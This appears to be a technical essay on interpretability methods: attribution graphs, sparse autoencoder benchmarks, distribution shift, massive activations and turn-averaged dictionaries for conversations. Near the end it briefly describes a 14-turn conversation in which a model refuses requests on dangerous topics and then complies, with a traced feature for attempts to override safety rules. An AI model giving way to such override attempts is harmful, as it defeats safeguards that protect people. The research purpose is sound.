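To complete the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model has to infer the relation between the first two terms and apply it to the third. On this prompt, the CLT collapsed a seven-step chain of repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. Besides this repetition, the per-layer transcoders' graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the later layers.

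Denmark is the answer, so this exchange is arguably the part of the computation most worth seeing, but the CLT graph omits it. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT graph is unfaithful here if the model works this way. They could notice the discrepancy because the prompt is short enough to trace with both kinds of dictionary and compare the results. The Dallas graph also came from a CLT, so it may be missing similar exchanges between Dallas and Texas.

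### Known and unknown names

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked in a chat which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known people and known answers suppress it, which lets the model answer.

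When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. The same circuit helps explain a mistake the model makes without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it names a famous one he didn't write. Several "known answer" features are weakly active on that prompt, apparently because the name is familiar, and strongly suppressing them makes the model decline to answer.

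Some interventions failed. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did have an effect required strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that they found only part of the mechanism.

By default, attribution graphs show only active features, so they omit the key fact about the Jordan prompt, which is that the "can't answer" features are *off*. The researchers found these suppressed features by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person. This method requires a matching prompt that differs in the relevant respect, which is easy to write for a one-line question about an athlete but much harder for a long document.

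### Several clues at once

The medical prompts in the same paper come closer to composition. One describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and the question is which other symptom to check. The model's answer is visual disturbances. The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the graph contains preeclampsia features that receive input from the features for her symptoms. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure. Suppressing the preeclampsia features changes the answer to decreased appetite, which fits the model's second candidate diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

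That prompt is about 45 words long and has textbook symptoms. Another, of about 100 words, describes a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model outputs a question about chest pain. The graph for this prompt was harder to read. Features for heart failure received input from the relevant symptoms, but those for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) received only weak input from any symptom in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. The second prompt is both longer and more ambiguous, so the two examples don't show whether length or ambiguity made the graph harder to read.

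### A benchmark built by hand

Case studies like these have no known correct explanation to check the results against. Researchers can get a close substitute by studying a behaviour that has already been explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* does this with how GPT-2 compares numbers. Goodfire found that CLTs could recover interesting structure with limited human guidance, but also saw hints that different kinds of dictionary may break the same mechanism into different parts.

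Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a full benchmark for one task. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found the attention heads responsible, which detect the repeated name, exclude it and copy the other one. (The answer is in the prompt, so this is a test of tracking names rather than recalling facts.) Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the name that should come next (IO), the repeated name (S) and which of the two appears first (Pos). They then computed a vector for every value of every attribute. For example,

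$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p)=\text{Mary}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big]$$

is the average activation over prompts where "Mary" is the right answer, minus the average over all prompts. The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus one vector for each attribute:

$$\hat a(p) = \mathbb{E}[a(p)] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

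This is a dictionary too, but people chose its features using knowledge of the task. SAEs can be judged against it without anyone knowing the model's "true" features.

The benchmark has three tests. The first measures how well the reconstructions can replace the real activations, and it has two parts, sufficiency and necessity. Both use the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averages about 3.3 in the unaltered model, which makes the right name roughly 27 times as probable as the wrong one.

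For sufficiency, the researchers replace the activations of a group of attention heads with their reconstructions and see how much of the 3.3 remains. If it drops to 3.0, say, the score is 0.91. For necessity they do the opposite, replacing each activation with

$$\mathbb{E}[a(p)] + \big(a(p) - \hat a(p)\big)$$

which keeps only the average and whatever the dictionary missed. If the model can still tell the names apart, the dictionary left out something the model needs. A dictionary could do well on sufficiency and badly on necessity if the model stores the same information twice.

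The second test measures control. The researchers edit a few features, whatever those features seem to mean, to try to change one attribute inside the model, such as the name "Mary" to another name. The third test takes the features' meanings into account. The researchers score how well each feature's activity matches a known attribute, such as "the right name is Mary", and then check whether editing the features with the relevant descriptions has the effect those descriptions imply.

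SAEs did fairly well. Both those trained only on sentences of this form and those trained on general web text had interpretable features for the task. Some of the SAEs trained on the task's sentences let the researchers edit attributes about as effectively as the hand-built dictionary did. Newer designs such as TopK did well. This is close to a best case, because describing one sentence template is easier than describing text in general. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs tended to split what looks like a single concept into many features.

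This benchmark would be hard to apply to long prompts because someone must first list the attributes the model uses, and the choice of attributes matters a great deal. Makelov and colleagues had an earlier circuit analysis to guide them, and the other attributes they tried worked no better. Nobody knows which attributes to list for a long prompt such as the minutes of a tenants' meeting.

### Groups of features that are active together

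In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall without attribution graphs. They ran Gemma 2 2B with ready-made SAEs of 16,384 features per layer and kept the five most active features at each token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded any feature active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features formed separate clusters, a few of which had a large effect on the answer when switched off.

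If a cluster really stands for China, replacing it with the Nigeria cluster should make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. Deng and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task. They swapped the concept (China for Nigeria), the relation (capital for language) or both, using differently worded prompts from the ones that had supplied the clusters. The average success rates were:

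| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of a country | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of a word into Spanish, French or German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalisation or first letter of a verb | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The method works much better on countries than on verbs. Neither model errors nor prompt length explains the difference, because the model answered all the original questions correctly and all the prompts were short. Every attempt to switch the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense failed. Deng and colleagues suspect that the translation and verb tasks combine concepts and relations in more complex ways, which a single cluster for each can't capture. Success on capitals therefore does not reliably predict success even on other one-line questions.

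The way the researchers chose clusters also favored the country results. For those tasks, they switched clusters off and kept the ones that changed the answers most sensibly. Testing a cluster on different wording from that used to find it is a real check, but the clusters had already passed one intervention test before the scoring began.

The features' published descriptions were often useless for finding the right clusters. No cluster from the prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain, some clusters for "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, and some clusters for translation languages had descriptions about programming. Explaining these prompts from the descriptions alone would have led to wrong conclusions. The Spain clusters could still steer the model, so a group of features can work even when its descriptions are wrong.

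### Labelling graphs automatically

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, name features by testing each one on purpose-written sentences. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes a few of these "probes", such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The pipeline records where each feature is most active on every probe, and fixed rules then assign the feature a role and a name. One feature peaks on "is" in the original prompt, but across the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". The rules therefore label it "Say (capital)" rather than as a detector for "is".

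They applied this to Gemma-2-2B and a public CLT with about 2.5 million features. To test the labels, they suppressed the features for one item and amplified the corresponding features for another, in 44,596 interventions across four kinds of two-step question. They ran the same kind of swap with random features from the same layers, and with the features that had the most influence in the graph, regardless of label. A swap counts as successful if the model's continuation contains the first piece of the new answer.

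| Question | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The gap between the labelled features and the controls is large. Birardi and Paulo let attention respond to the change instead of freezing it, so the method did not guarantee the effects. Each question has three fields to swap (Dallas, Texas and Austin, for example), and the score for a pair is the best result over all seven combinations of fields, after a search for a better amplification strength where the default failed. A researcher who fixed one combination beforehand should therefore expect a lower success rate. The comparison with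 the controls is still reasonably fair, because Birardi and Paulo also searched over strengths for them.

One of the three fields is the answer itself. Amplifying Austin features should make the model write "Austin" whether or not it normally reaches that answer through Texas. Such hits show that the labels are accurate, but they are weaker evidence of two-step reasoning than the swap of Texas for California, which changed only the middle step.

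Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, also had a human-made grouping for the Dallas graph. It contains 21 features, with a replacement score of 0.30 and a completeness score of 0.70. The automatic grouping contains 458 features, with scores of 0.53 and 0.83 respectively. Birardi and Paulo used each grouping to try to change the model's answer to Austin on prompts about the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with the automatic grouping and 38 with the human-made one.

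A group with 22 times as many features covered much more of the computation but was barely better at changing the answer. Features that can steer a model don't necessarily explain most of what it does. When presenting an earlier version of the pipeline, Birardi expressed medium confidence in it for short factual prompts on a small model and low confidence that it would work on long chains of reasoning without changes.

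### Which prompts, and how many

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. They call these cases a biased sample and existence proofs, meaning that the mechanisms occur in the cases shown and may or may not occur elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues also chose cases in which attention was not central to the computation. They had found many others, including multiple-choice questions, where frozen attention made the graphs nearly useless.

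The estimate of "about a quarter" isn't specific to factual prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also studied poems, sums, refusals and attempts to trick the model, and they don't break the estimate down by type. They also used their own judgement to decide what counted as satisfying. The rate for simple facts could well be higher, since those computations are probably among the easiest to follow. It could also vary widely between kinds of fact, as it does in the swap experiments, where success ranges from 19% for painters to 96% for countries.

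Unlike the case studies, those experiments have a clear denominator for calculating a success rate, but they measure only whether a group of features can change an answer in the expected direction on a fixed template. The case studies support more detailed accounts of particular prompts. For the Dallas prompt, there is strong evidence that the model has an intermediate Texas step and can use it, but that step is only one part of the computation on one prompt.

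To measure a success rate properly, researchers would have to draw factual prompts at random, decide beforehand what counts as an explanation, and report the failures. The labour is a serious obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. At two hours each, reading the graphs for 250 random prompts would take one person about three months of full-time work.

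## Text longer than, or unlike, the training text

Researchers often train dictionaries on sequences of only 64 or 128 tokens. Prompts of tens of words fit within these lengths and are quicker to trace than longer ones. When a new text produces activations that were rare or absent in training (a distribution shift), the dictionary's error may be much higher than on the training text.

Text that is longer than, or unlike, the dictionary's training text may still be familiar to the language model. The model usually learned from far more text, in longer sequences, so it can handle a passage well while the dictionary misdescribes what it computes. Conversely, a bizarre text may produce activations similar to those the dictionary was trained on.

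Adding a third entry to the activations in the earlier example with "French", "city" and "Paris" shows how a shift causes errors. Suppose this entry is zero throughout the training text and large at later positions. The encoder weights for "Paris" are (0.6, 0.8, 0.5). The 0.5 is left over from the random starting values, and training didn't change it because it was always multiplied by zero. Deep in a long text, the activation (0, 0, 10) gives a dot product of 5, which is above the threshold of 4.5. "Paris" is then active in a passage unrelated to Paris, and the reconstruction, (3, 4, 0), is wrong in all three entries.

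Distribution shift is a separate problem from composition. The long article about the Eiffel Tower could cause it, but the short prompt about Alice and Bob probably wouldn't.

### GPT-2 beyond 128 tokens

In February 2024, two researchers ran the first careful test of this. They used a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small that had been trained on 128-token sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web text. They tested the SAEs on 100,000 tokens from the same collection, but in contexts of 1,024 tokens, the most that GPT-2 accepts. The model was still within its normal range, so only the later positions were new to the SAEs.

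The researchers measured three things at each position: the number of active features (L0), the reconstruction error, and the rise in GPT-2's prediction loss when a reconstruction replaced one layer's activations. All three were normal up to position 128 and then rose steeply. The SAEs for early layers degraded most, while the last layer's SAE performed well until about position 200. Using more features normally lowers an SAE's error, so the rise in both L0 and error suggests that the encoder was activating the wrong features. Unusually large activations can't be the cause, since the activation vectors at late positions were on average very slightly shorter than those at early ones.

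In the Lambada test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage a few sentences long. GPT-2 got 26.6% of 1,000 passages right. Replacing an early layer's activations with reconstructions did little harm, while replacing a late layer's did appreciably more. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing noun. GPT-2 got 41.9% right, but its accuracy fell to about zero with reconstructions in an early layer and to about two thirds of its original level with reconstructions in a late layer. The early-layer failure on the longer passages is what the position-by-position measurements would predict, but the two tests differ in more than length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length.

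One reader of these results suggested that GPT-2's position vectors are the cause. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector, with a separately learned one for each of its 1,024 positions. When an SAE is trained on 128-token sequences, 896 of these vectors are absent from its training data. The reader proposed subtracting the position vector before applying the SAE and adding it back afterwards.

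The experimenters agreed that position probably explained most of the error at the model's input, where an activation is just a token vector plus a position vector. They doubted that it explained the error in later layers. Activations there are about ten times as large, so the original position vector is only a small part of them.

Later measurements make position a somewhat more plausible cause of reconstruction error than that reply implied. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used a linear regression to predict the logarithm of a token's position from GPT-2's activations halfway through the model. The regression explained 99% of the variance on new articles. Position is therefore easy to predict from the middle layers, but the signal may still be too small to cause much reconstruction error.

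Dictionaries themselves can also cause a shift. In another experiment, limited to the first 100 tokens so that length played no part, the two researchers replaced an early layer's activations with reconstructions and then applied the SAEs for later layers. The later SAEs mostly had higher error and L0 than on the unaltered model. A full replacement model has this problem at every layer.

### A few enormous activations

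Some of the apparent damage from long contexts comes from the way researchers calculate the error. At a few tokens, most often the first in the context, language models produce values far larger than all others. These "massive activations" cause attention heads to put much of their weight on those tokens, largely regardless of what the text is about. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, a single direction, which they call PC1 (first principal component), accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the activations.

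Normalised error, here the squared error divided by the variance, is a weighted average of the error along PC1 and the error in everything else. With $w$ for PC1's share of the variance,

$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total is roughly $(1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.9989 and $E_{\text{rest}}$ is 0.33, which gives a total of about 0.0004. The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance outside PC1.

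Context length changes $w$. Delisle and Tan ran a public SAE for the small model Pythia-160M on 100,000 tokens, divided into contexts of three different lengths:

| Context length | PC1's share of variance | Total error | Error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 tokens | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 tokens | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

As contexts get longer, the total error rises fivefold, while the error outside PC1 falls slightly. Cutting 100,000 tokens into short contexts produces roughly 800 first tokens, while cutting them into the longest contexts produces about 50. First tokens carry much of the variance that is easy to reconstruct, so the long contexts contain much less of it. The total error alone would wrongly suggest that the SAE breaks down on long text.

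This doesn't account for the GPT-2 result. That experiment measured each position separately and left out the first token, and the model's predictions got worse along with the reconstructions. The Pythia table doesn't show that SAEs work beyond their training length, because Delisle and Tan don't give the length at which the Pythia SAE was trained. Still, three quarters of the tokens in the longest contexts come after position 512, so a collapse like GPT-2's at those positions would have shown up in the average. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia adds no position vectors to its residual stream and uses position only inside attention. The difference in results fits the position explanation, but the two experiments used different models and dictionaries.

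Massive activations distort training as well as scores. A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly elsewhere, as long as their perpendicular components cancel. For example, two features tilted 60 degrees to either side of PC1, each with strength 100, add up to 100 along PC1, and their perpendicular components of about +87 and −87 cancel. Switching off either feature leaves a large perpendicular error, which harms the model's predictions and makes the switched-off feature look important.

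In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage when switched off had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start. An explanation built from the most important features could consist largely of features specific to one training run. These features also use up the sparsity budget. In three of the models, including GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 features allowed on a token with massive activations were partly aligned with PC1, which left almost none to describe the token's content.

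As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This lowered the error outside PC1 in every model they tested, by 0.8% to 34%.

Leaving out the extreme tokens during training is less safe, because it can create a distribution shift within ordinary text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), an open suite of SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, filtered such tokens from its training data. Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs on an early layer of Qwen3-8B. Its normalised error was 0.24 on ordinary tokens, but including the remaining 0.8% of tokens raised it to 1.02, which is worse than always guessing the average activation.

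### Conditions that a well-fitted dictionary meets

Reconstruction error can show that a dictionary fits a text poorly, but it gives little information about why. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives how features must relate to one another at a minimum of the training loss. The theory assumes an L1 penalty, feature directions of length 1, and the best possible feature strengths for each token, without the limits of an encoder.

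Let $u_j(x) = f_j(x)/\text{mean}(f_j)$ be the strength of feature $j$ relative to its average over all tokens, and let $\theta_{ij}$ be the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$. Dorrell's condition for feature $i$ concerns the tokens on which it is off:

$$\big(1-\cos\theta_{i1},\; 1-\cos\theta_{i2},\;\dots\big) \in \text{conv}\,\{\,u(x) : f_i(x) = 0\,\}$$

The right-hand side is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the vectors $u(x)$ on those tokens. For just two features that are both off on at least one token, the condition reduces to

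$$1-\cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; \max_{x:\,f_i(x)=0} u_j(x)$$

If the directions are at right angles, the left side is 1, so feature $j$ must reach at least its average strength on some token where feature $i$ is off. A feature that is active only when another is active can't meet this condition unless the two directions are identical.

Dorrell gives the example of "labrador" and "dog". Suppose the two directions are at right angles and a token about a labrador contains both with strength 1. Using a separate feature for each gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which lowers the penalty. Since every labrador is a dog, the dictionary can give "labrador" this combined direction and leave "dog" off for labradors, without doing worse on other tokens. Researchers call the resulting gap in the general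 feature "absorption". In one known case, a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short".

Under a second condition, the dictionary can leave a pattern in its error only if, for every feature, the pattern varies enough on tokens where that feature is off. Otherwise, having an existing feature represent the pattern would lower the loss. Dorrell expresses this condition as a ratio that should be no higher than 1.

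Dorrell checked both conditions on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, from the same public set as in the 2024 experiment. None of 14 million ordered pairs of features broke the first condition on OpenWebText, which the SAE was trained on, or on English Wikipedia. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The ratio for the second condition was 0.19–0.35 on OpenWebText and on English, French and German Wikipedia. It was 0.45–0.81 on the Pile, a more mixed collection, and 1.0–1.9 on code. The 1.9 came from a much smaller SAE, while the main SAE barely exceeded the limit.

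The pairs that failed show how a feature's name can stop being useful. One feature responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé" or "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, it is active so widely that a grammatical feature for "as" and "like" is never active without it, whereas in ordinary English prose such grammatical features are almost always active without it. In another pair, one feature responds to stray spaces in prose and the other to islands and beaches. In Python code, the "islands" feature is active only within runs of indentation, so a name based on ordinary web text would wrongly suggest that the code mentions islands.

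Dorrell also applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers of GPT-2. It produced no failing pairs at layers 7 or 9, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. Of the 22 pairs at layer 6, 18 involved a single position-dependent feature. At layer 8, this feature is active on 6–38% of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never later. A dictionary with such features can distinguish early from late positions within 128 tokens, but it could not have learned anything specific to position 600.

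A failure on this test is more informative than a pass, because a single suitable token can satisfy the pairwise condition, and Dorrell stresses that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. At layer 7, no pairs failed even though the SAE's normalised error was 0.30, twice its value at layer 8. At layer 10, the error was 1.38 and only three pairs failed. The results are good evidence that other languages and code cause a shift, but they don't measure the effect of length, because all the test texts came in contexts of 128 tokens.

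### Training on longer and broader text

Many dictionaries are still trained on short passages. Delisle and Tan cut their training texts at 128 tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 256 tokens in its main experiments, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses 512, or about 400 English words. A 2,000-word prompt is about five times that length. Some SAEs have also been trained only on the openings of documents. The Pythia-70M SAEs used in *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), for example, were trained on the first 128 tokens of each document.

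Longer training sequences take more compute, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives some reason to think they don't always change what a dictionary learns. Its SAEs learn a number for each feature that describes how much the feature's activity persists from token to token. The median rose only from 0.122 to 0.151 as training sequences grew from 32 to 512 tokens. This suggests that sequence length has little effect on this one property over that range, but it doesn't show how well an SAE trained on short sequences reconstructs later positions.

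The variety of training text has grown more visibly than its length. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE trained on a base model also has a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model.

Outsiders often have difficulty judging whether a prompt resembles a dictionary's training text. *Llama Scope* (2024) compares four large sets of SAEs from that year, three of which used proprietary data.

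Muhamed and colleagues show that training an SAE on better-matched text helps. They used a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in OpenWebText, then trained a Gemma model's general SAE further on that text. At the same sparsity, the model predicted physics text better with this SAE in place than with one trained further on all of OpenWebText. The physics-focused SAE's features also covered more of the rare physics words.

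However, specialising a dictionary can make it worse on other text. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on the original sample, results improved on similar papers but worsened on physics questions written in another format. A dictionary trained on broad text can miss rare concepts, because it has a limited number of features. Templeton and colleagues found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. They estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary of about a billion features.

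Training on longer sequences should repair most of the failure seen in GPT-2, whose SAEs worked well at the positions they were trained on. Training on broader text should do the same for failures like those on French and Python, provided the dictionary is large enough. These changes would most improve the explanation of the encyclopaedia article about the Eiffel Tower, and would not improve that of the prompt about Alice and Bob. For the minutes of the tenants' meeting, a better-trained dictionary would list the features at each token more accurately, but the list still wouldn't show which of the nine addresses belongs to the person who offered to host.

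## Features of whole passages instead of single tokens

A list of the features at each token would also be very long, because it grows in proportion to the text. The minutes of the tenants' meeting are roughly 2,700 tokens long, so with 128 active features per token, the list would have about 350,000 entries for a single layer.

Attribution graphs also grow with the number of tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* gives the example of a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, with SAEs at four layers and 128 active features per token at each layer. A graph with one node per active feature per token has 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 nodes, while one with a node per active feature per turn has 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so this 25-fold reduction can remove more than 99% of the edges.

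Length is only half of the problem, because nothing in a standard SAE's training favours features that describe a passage. The loss is a sum of separate errors, one per token, and it would be the same if someone shuffled all the tokens' activations. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, restate this as an assumption about probabilities. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable features under the prior

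$$P\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_T)\big) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda S(f(x_t))}$$

The prior is a product with one factor per token. Under this prior, the features at one token are independent of the features at the next, and the expected number of active features is the same at token 5 as at token 500.

Real activations fit this assumption badly. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations (roughly, the number of independent ways they vary) rose steadily with position in the text. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation, whereas 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22%.

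Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE must break up the structure of the activations if it can use too few features at once. When activations vary locally in more ways than the number of features the SAE can use, it can keep its error low only by giving different sets of features to nearly identical activations. By this argument, the sets of active features should become less stable late in a text, where the local dimension of the activations is highest.

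Many sparse dictionary features are tied to single words. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 50 features in one public dictionary whose descriptions contain the word "the". But the model's activations also contain information about the wider passage. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* shows that after a feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder activates, activations at later tokens still point partly in that feature's direction. This alignment fades more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents, so it depends on the document having a continuing subject.

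### Averaging a turn

Turn-averaged SAEs, which researchers at Anthropic and in its fellows programme introduced in June 2026, change only the training data. For a turn $T$, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, they average the activations of all its tokens and train the SAE to reconstruct that average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x}))\rVert_2^2$$

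Here enc is the SAE's encoder and dec is its decoder. An average has as many entries as a single activation, so the architecture stays the same. The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 128 of which were active per turn. Their collection of chatbot conversations supplied about 1.6 million averages, compared with 266 million tokens for an ordinary SAE.

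Averaging activations over a turn keeps whatever is present throughout and dilutes the rest. Suppose a turn has 100 tokens, and each activation contains a "cookery" direction with strength 1 and a direction for the current word with strength 5. If every word is different, the average contains "cookery" with strength 1 and each word with strength 0.05. The topic is now twenty times stronger than any one word, although it was five times weaker than the current word at each token. A word that fills 20 of the 100 positions would also have strength 1 in the average, while a name that occurs once would almost disappear.

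The researchers also wanted a dictionary that could describe both turns and tokens. One version uses two separate SAEs, one for a turn's average $\bar{x}$ and one for each token's deviation from it, $x_t - \bar{x}$. This makes it impossible to trace influence from turn features to token features, because adding the same vector to every token in a turn changes the average but not the deviations.

The nested version uses one SAE and asks an inner group of features to reconstruct the average, while all the features together reconstruct each token:

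$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert x_t - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(x_t))\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \bar{x} - \text{dec}_{\text{inner}}(\text{enc}_{\text{inner}}(\bar{x}))\rVert_2^2$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and put half of the features in the inner group. They measured the squared error of all four designs on both kinds of input and divided it by the average squared length of the input, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1.

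| Design | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Two separate SAEs | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE does worse on single tokens than returning zero would. Averages and single activations mostly lie in different regions of the space, so giving either SAE the other's input causes a distribution shift. The nested SAE handles both with a small loss in performance. A dictionary can also depend on who is speaking. At the latest layer tested, SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns had an error of 0.088 on those turns and 0.272 on the user's. Training on both kinds of turn reduced the error on user turns to 0.101.

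### Describing a turn and recognising it

Turn-averaged features can capture properties that no single word reveals. One test turn was the false statement that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. Its turn-averaged features included one described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The per-token features covered digits and numerical reasoning, but none indicated a mistake.

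The researchers chose that example by hand, so they also ran two larger tests on 2,000 turns. For the per-token SAEs, they first had to produce a single list of features for each whole turn. They made one list by summing each feature's activity over the tokens and another by taking its maximum.

The first test measured coverage. Claude summarised each turn under 24 headings, such as topic, tone, intent and degree of certainty. A Claude model then compared two lists of feature descriptions and chose the one that covered the summary more fully. Turn-averaged features won 87.9% of these comparisons on average, and 79.7% against per-token features ranked by maximum activity.

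The second test reversed that result. The judge saw one list of features and ten texts, and had to pick the text the list came from. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with per-token features ranked by maximum activity and 73.9% with turn-averaged features. Rare words are excellent clues to a text's identity, and averaging removes most of those clues.

The coverage result depends heavily on how the researchers prompted the judge. In a separate check, turn-averaged features won 83.1% of comparisons when the judge wrote its whole reply, but 49.1% when the researchers wrote the first words of the reply. With a smaller Claude model, the effect was reversed, with 62.7% when the model wrote the whole reply and 82.7% when the researchers started it. The researchers regard the 49.1% result as a failure of the judge.

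Turn-averaged features also scored highest on a measure that uses no judge, the numerical similarity between descriptions and summaries, at 0.663 against 0.647 and 0.617 for the two per-token lists. The advantage is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The test also favours turn-averaged features because its headings mostly concern the turn as a whole, and because the model that named those features was given complete turns, while the one that named per-token features was given highlighted words.

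The nested SAE reconstructed averages almost as well as the turn-averaged SAE and came second on the similarity measure, but its better version won only 31.5% of the judge's comparisons. Low reconstruction error evidently doesn't guarantee that a dictionary describes a turn well.

The longest texts in the study were a document about investment of 26,920 tokens and a computer graphics paper of 30,023, each treated as a single turn. They were about 150 times longer than the average training example. The turn-averaged SAE still found suitable features, including "Technical explanations of computer graphics and 3D concepts", a subject absent from the per-token list. This is encouraging, but the researchers picked these two documents from about 50. The graphics paper presents a method for drawing grass in real time, but none of the features shown mentions grass.

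### Attribution graphs of conversations

The researchers trained SAEs at four layers and built graphs in which each node represents one feature over one whole turn. An edge's weight estimates how much the source feature affects the target feature, averaged over the tokens of both turns. Using whole turns keeps the graphs manageable even for fairly long conversations. The graph for a 14-turn conversation had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and the usual pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges.

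In that conversation the model first refuses a user's requests, then complies, and ends by repeating itself. Working backwards by hand, the researchers traced the repetition to a feature for attempts to override the model's safety rules, and then to features for safety disclaimers and dangerous topics in earlier turns. The same procedure with the per-token dictionary, which had no feature for such attempts, led to features for chemical names and the data format JSON.

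The turn-averaged account is much easier to follow, but its coherence doesn't prove that the model worked this way. The researchers tested edge weights on other, shorter conversations, and they don't report switching off the features in this conversation to see whether the repetition stopped.

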